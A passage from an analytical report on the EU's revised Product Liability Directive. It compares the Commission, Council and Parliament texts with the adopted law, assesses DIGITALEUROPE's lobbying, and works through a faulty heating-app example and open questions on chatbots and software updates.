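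Their most striking figure, an average increase of 25 per cent in companies' liability premiums, is less reliable. They wrote that the Commission's own estimates implied it, but they reached it by adding up increases for software developers alone. Their total included about 3 percentage points for privacy breaches, discrimination and emotional harm, which the Commission had decided not to cover. Without those harms the total is about 22 per cent, or 17 per cent if the law covers only safety-relevant software. The Commission also applied the increases only to the strict liability part of the premium. If that part is 2 per cent of a developer's premium, a 25 per cent increase in it raises the whole premium by 0.5 per cent.

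ECIPE's statistical analysis did not measure the effects of liability law. Because no suitable data on liability rules existed, Bauer and Sisto used an index of regulatory quality, which rates how well governments make rules that allow private business to develop. They compared it with the output of industries in 26 EU countries from 2014 to 2020 and found the strongest relationship in digital and technology-intensive industries. They cautioned that this correlation did not prove causation, but still concluded in their summary that even a small increase in perceived risk "would have a significant negative impact" on those industries. They based their predictions that companies would withdraw products from the EU and that insurers would refuse cover on reasoning and the views of industry.

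Bauer and Sisto also cited two studies that looked at liability more directly. An American study found that limits on product liability were followed by more businesses, jobs and production in the industries most exposed to claims. A study of medicines found that liability sometimes led companies to raise prices or withdraw products. Both make the concern about costs more plausible, although American litigation is a doubtful guide to Europe. They acknowledged that outside funding of lawsuits, one of the main causes of rising claims in the United States, was uncommon in Europe.

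DIGITALEUROPE's March 2023 position paper on the proposal, *Creating a proportionate Product Liability Directive*, has been cited among industry papers objecting that non-material harm is hard to quantify. The association had therefore already commented on the proposal in 2023 before the joint letter of October, and the letter's requests are not a complete list of what DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

The European Commission forecast about 5 per cent more court cases over complex products and 2 per cent more overall from looser limits on claims. It thought presumptions would make complex cases shorter and cheaper. But it expected producers to settle small claims once the €500 threshold had gone, because fighting them in court would cost too much. That partly supports the October letter's warning about settlements, although a company may also settle a small claim because it is justified.

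Claims under the new directive cannot yet show who was right, because it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2022 the Commission planned to evaluate the new rules five years after transposition, using reported cases and the views of those affected. Even that evaluation may not reveal how many injured people never claimed.

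## What the final directive accepted and refused

All three EU institutions had written positions before DIGITALEUROPE sent its letter on 20 October 2023. The Commission had made its proposal a year earlier, the Council of the EU (2023) had settled its mandate in June, and Parliament's committees had voted on 9 October on the text in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2023). The final law is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

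| Subject | Commission, September 2022 | Council, June 2023 | Parliament, October 2023 | Adopted directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, including AI | A product | A product | A product | A product |
| Free and open-source software | Excluded if non-commercial, but only in the preamble | No article on it | Excluded unless supplied for a price or for personal data | Excluded if non-commercial |
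| Lost data | Covered unless used only for work | Covered unless used only for work | Covered if never used for work, irreversibly damaged and worth over €1,000 | Covered if not used for work; no minimum |
| €500 threshold for property | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Limit on disclosure | "Necessary and proportionate" | Same | Same | Same |
| Defendant's right to request evidence | None | None | Yes | Yes, if the defendant shows a need |
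| What a claimant must show in a complex case | Product contributed to the damage; defect or causal link likely | Defect or causal link likely | Contribution possible; defect or causal link possible | Defect or causal link likely |
| Small software makers | No special rule | No special rule | Exempt if another business is liable | Liable, but a contract can protect them from the manufacturer they supply |

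Set against the letter's requests, the result is mixed:

| Request in the letter | Result | Origin of the adopted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the presumptions significantly | Partly met | Negotiators dropped "possible" after the letter, but the Council had used "likely" since June |
| Clarify what a claimant must prove first | Partly met | Guidance in the preamble, much of it from the 2022 proposal |
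| Limit disclosure to what is "strictly" necessary and proportionate | Partly met | In the 2022 proposal, without "strictly" |
| Let defendants request evidence | Met | Parliament's text, from before the letter; the Council accepted it afterwards |
| Investigate the effects of covering software | Refused | Software was a product in every version |
| Set a threshold for data loss | Refused | Negotiators dropped Parliament's €1,000 after the letter |
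| Clarify which data losses qualify | Met | Mostly Parliament's text, from before the letter |
| Reassess the whole set of measures | Refused | None |

### The rules on proof

Article 10 of the new directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. But a court must presume the defect or the causal link if she "faces excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that one or the other is "likely". The directive did not adopt Parliament's wording, "possible".

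A week before their deal, the negotiators were still arguing over the word "possible". In a table of negotiating positions dated 7 December 2023, the Council objected that the word would require a defendant to prove that something was impossible, and so seemed to reverse the burden of proof. Parliament replied that its text balanced the two parties by requiring "relevant evidence". The Commission preferred the Council's wording. The Council's objection closely resembles the one in DIGITALEUROPE's letter, but the Council had chosen "likely" four months before the letter.

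In other respects the adopted presumption is broader than the one the Commission proposed. The Commission's version applied only to difficulties caused by technical or scientific complexity, whereas the adopted text says "in particular", which lets a court consider other causes. The claimant also no longer has to show separately that the product contributed to her damage. But the presumption applies only if her difficulties remain "despite the disclosure of evidence", so a company that hands over clear and complete records could stop her from using the presumption.

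The letter had called "excessive difficulties" a vague concept, and the term is still in the law without a definition. According to the preamble, judges should consider how complex the product, the technology (such as machine learning) and the data are. A claimant has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain how an AI system works.

The preamble also implies that "likely" is a lower standard than the usual one, which in many countries is a high degree of probability, but it doesn't define how much lower. The "likely" standard may change little in Ireland, where a civil claimant ordinarily needs to show only that her case is more probable than not.

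### Disclosure and trade secrets

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim" can obtain disclosure of "relevant evidence that is at the defendant's disposal". Disclosure must be "limited to what is necessary and proportionate", and courts must consider both sides' interest in protecting confidential information and trade secrets.

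Most of these limits were already in the 2022 proposal. The negotiators added Parliament's warning against "non-specific searches", but put it in the preamble. They also made clear in Article 9 that a court can protect a trade secret both during and after the proceedings, a point the Commission had put only in its preamble. To protect a secret, a judge can, for example, close a hearing to all but a few people or give the claimant a redacted document.

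The directive also created some new work for companies. A court can order either side to present evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Parliament had wanted this to apply automatically, and the Council had worried about the burden on businesses. According to the preamble, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. For a software company, that could mean turning thousands of error logs into a readable summary. The directive therefore does little to address the concern in the letter about pre-trial costs.

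The defendant's new right to request evidence is weaker than the claimant's. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive sets no such penalty for claimants who withhold evidence, leaving any sanction to national law.

### Data loss and the old thresholds

Data loss was among the last points settled. On 7 December the negotiators had not agreed on a text, and Parliament was still considering whether to accept claims for reversible losses. The final version dropped both the €1,000 minimum and the requirement that the damage be irreversible.

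Parliament did win a different restriction, on claims for data. If a claimant uses both a laptop and the files on it partly for work, she can recover for the laptop but not for the files. The preamble justifies this by the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases", almost the same reason Parliament had given for its €1,000 threshold. The negotiators may have accepted the narrower category of data in exchange for dropping the threshold, although the table does not record such a bargain.

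According to the preamble, people can claim the cost of recovering or restoring data, but they have usually suffered no material loss if they can restore it from a backup for free. Data leaks remain a matter for data protection law.

The final directive restored none of the old financial limits. The €500 threshold is gone, and Article 15 prevents member states from limiting a company's liability in national law, which rules out the old €70 million cap. The expiry period for injuries that are slow to appear became 25 years, midway between the Council's 20 and Parliament's 30, and ten years longer than the Commission had proposed.

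### Software companies, large and small

The new directive covers software whether a customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as an online service. Software developers and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product. The Commission had already excluded source code for this reason, and the final preamble also excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. The eight associations behind the letter of 26 October had asked for that exclusion, but DIGITALEUROPE's letter did not mention it.

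Developers of free and open-source software gained some certainty when the exclusion for their software moved from the preamble into Article 2. But the negotiators kept the Commission's test of commercial activity instead of Parliament's broader wording. If a volunteer publishes a free code library and a carmaker builds it into a braking system, an injured driver can sue the carmaker over a defect in the library but cannot sue the volunteer.

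Small software makers got much less than the exemption Parliament had proposed. The Council had no equivalent, and the European Commission suggested a compromise that became Article 12(2). Under it, a small company stays fully liable to the injured person, but a manufacturer that builds the company's software into a product can make a binding agreement not to recover the cost of claims from the company.

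This helps only a company with enough bargaining power to obtain such a promise. It does not help a three-person firm that sells an app directly to the public, because no manufacturer stands between the firm and its customers. Such contracts already existed in some member states. DIGITALEUROPE's letter had not asked for an exemption for small companies.

### A faulty heating app under both laws

Suppose a woman buys a smart boiler and installs the heating app advertised with it. Another company develops the app, but the boiler maker presents it as part of the heating system. While she is away, a faulty update runs the boiler at full power for four days. The heat cracks a wooden cabinet, which costs €400 to repair. The update also erases the family photographs on her phone.

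Under the 1985 directive she would probably recover nothing. The app developer could argue that an app is not a product, and in some countries it would win. The boiler maker could argue that the boiler was sound when sold and that the update introduced the defect. Even if she overcame both arguments, her €400 loss is below the €500 threshold, and the directive does not cover lost data. She would have to try a claim in contract or negligence under national law.

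If the products reached the market after 9 December 2026, she could sue the developer, the boiler maker or both, and either might have to pay the full amount. The boiler maker is responsible for the app because it presented the app as part of its own product. It would not be responsible if it had only made the boiler compatible with other companies' apps. Neither company could avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale, since the update was within their control.

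She still has to prove her case, though this is easier for the cabinet. If the log shows that the boiler ran at full power with the app set to "off", she can argue that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court would then presume that the product was defective.

The loss of the photographs is harder to prove, because another app or the phone itself might have deleted them. She could ask the developer for its records of the update and of similar complaints. If it failed to disclose them, the court would presume a defect. If it disclosed thousands of pages that she could not realistically interpret, she could turn to the presumption for complex cases. It would help her to show that the photographs vanished minutes after the update and that other users had lost theirs too. The developer could then ask for records from her phone, and might rebut the presumption by showing that the app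 never had permission to open her photo library.

If she wins, she recovers the full €400 for the cabinet. If a specialist restores the photographs for €250, she can recover that as well, although Parliament's €1,000 threshold would have excluded it. If she had a free backup, she would have no material loss to claim.

If the photographs are permanently lost, their financial value may be close to zero. She can be compensated for their sentimental value, a non-material loss, only if national law allows it. Two families who lose similar photographs to the same update could therefore receive different amounts, depending on where they sue.

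### Whether DIGITALEUROPE influenced the text

DIGITALEUROPE had access to the people drafting the European Parliament's position. Parliament's report lists it, as "Digital Europe", among 28 bodies that gave input on the draft. Companies and trade associations make up 22 of the 28, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Insurance Europe. The other six include the consumer organisation BEUC and three national governments' offices in Brussels. The list is voluntary and does not show when these bodies gave their views or what they asked for.

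The two members leading the work, Pascal Arimont and Vlad-Marius Botoş, wrote in a statement attached to the report that they saw no need to cover data loss and wanted to ease the burden of proof only where a defect was "highly likely". Both views were closer to industry's than the text their committees adopted by 33 votes to 2. Lobbying may have helped to form these views, or the two may have held them anyway.

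DIGITALEUROPE's letter cannot have caused wording that was already in the 2022 proposal, the Council's mandate or Parliament's report. Its earlier lobbying might have influenced the Council's and Parliament's texts, since its position paper of March 2023 came before both. But influence is hard to trace, as with the defendant's right to request evidence. Parliament voted for that right before the letter, and the ten associations behind the May 2023 statement had made similar demands on disclosure. DIGITALEUROPE may also have raised it with the rapporteurs, but so may several of the other 21 businesses and associations on their list.

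The same problem affects the change from "possible" to "likely", the most valuable concession that the negotiators made to industry after the letter. The member states' governments, the Commission and much of European business supported the change. After the deal, AmCham EU hoped that the Commission and the Council had "defended their position" on the point, which suggests that it saw those two institutions as its main allies. DIGITALEUROPE's letter made the difference only if the Commission and the Council would have given way without it, and their positions before October make that unlikely.

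DIGITALEUROPE's letter proposed almost no wording, so its influence is hard to trace in the directive's text. Its one small textual demand, that disclosure be "strictly" necessary, failed. The data threshold is a better test of the industry's influence. Negotiators dropped it, even though Parliament had voted for €1,000 and some twenty associations had supported a threshold in the two industry letters of October 2023.

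### National laws and unsettled questions

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. A delay could hurt claimants, because a person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they could not simply ignore a €500 threshold still in national law.

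Governments may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it expressly allows this, as it does for the development risk defence. A country that already denies companies this defence can continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by the same deadline. A country that wants to remove it for the first time can do so only for specific types of product and in the public interest. National law still governs the ordinary standard of proof and the calculation of compensation, so a developer may have to pay more for the same faulty app in one country than in another.

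Chatbots raise the hardest question about scope. Under the directive, an AI system is a product but information is not, and a chatbot is an AI system that produces information. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and she follows the advice. The provider could argue that the text is like a mistake in an e-book, which the directive does not cover. She could answer that the software generated the text for her, and that its design made dangerous answers too likely.

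The preamble gives her some support, because it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would not make an otherwise defective product safe. But the directive does not define "information", so courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers text that a program writes in reply to a question.

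The line between software and services is also unclear. The directive covers software supplied as an online service but not "services as such". Presumably, a therapy app with no human involved is software and a video appointment with a human therapist is a service. A social network is harder to classify. If a teenager develops a medically recognised eating disorder after its recommendation system shows her extreme dieting videos, the directive covers that kind of injury, and it does not matter that the network is free. The company could still argue that it provides a service, or that the harm came from the content of the videos.

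Companies that adapt someone else's AI model also face uncertainty about their liability. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines a substantial modification, a change counts as one if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. Retraining a general chatbot to give medical advice might well qualify, but adjusting its tone for a bank's customers probably would not.

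The new directive's starting date is hard to apply to software. An app launched in 2024 may receive hundreds of updates after December 2026. Ordinary updates do not make it a new product, but a substantial modification does, including one that results from an AI system's continued learning. The directive does not specify whether a new download of an old app counts as placing a new product on the market. Until courts settle this, a developer and an injured user could disagree about whether the old or the new directive applies before they consider whether the app was defective.
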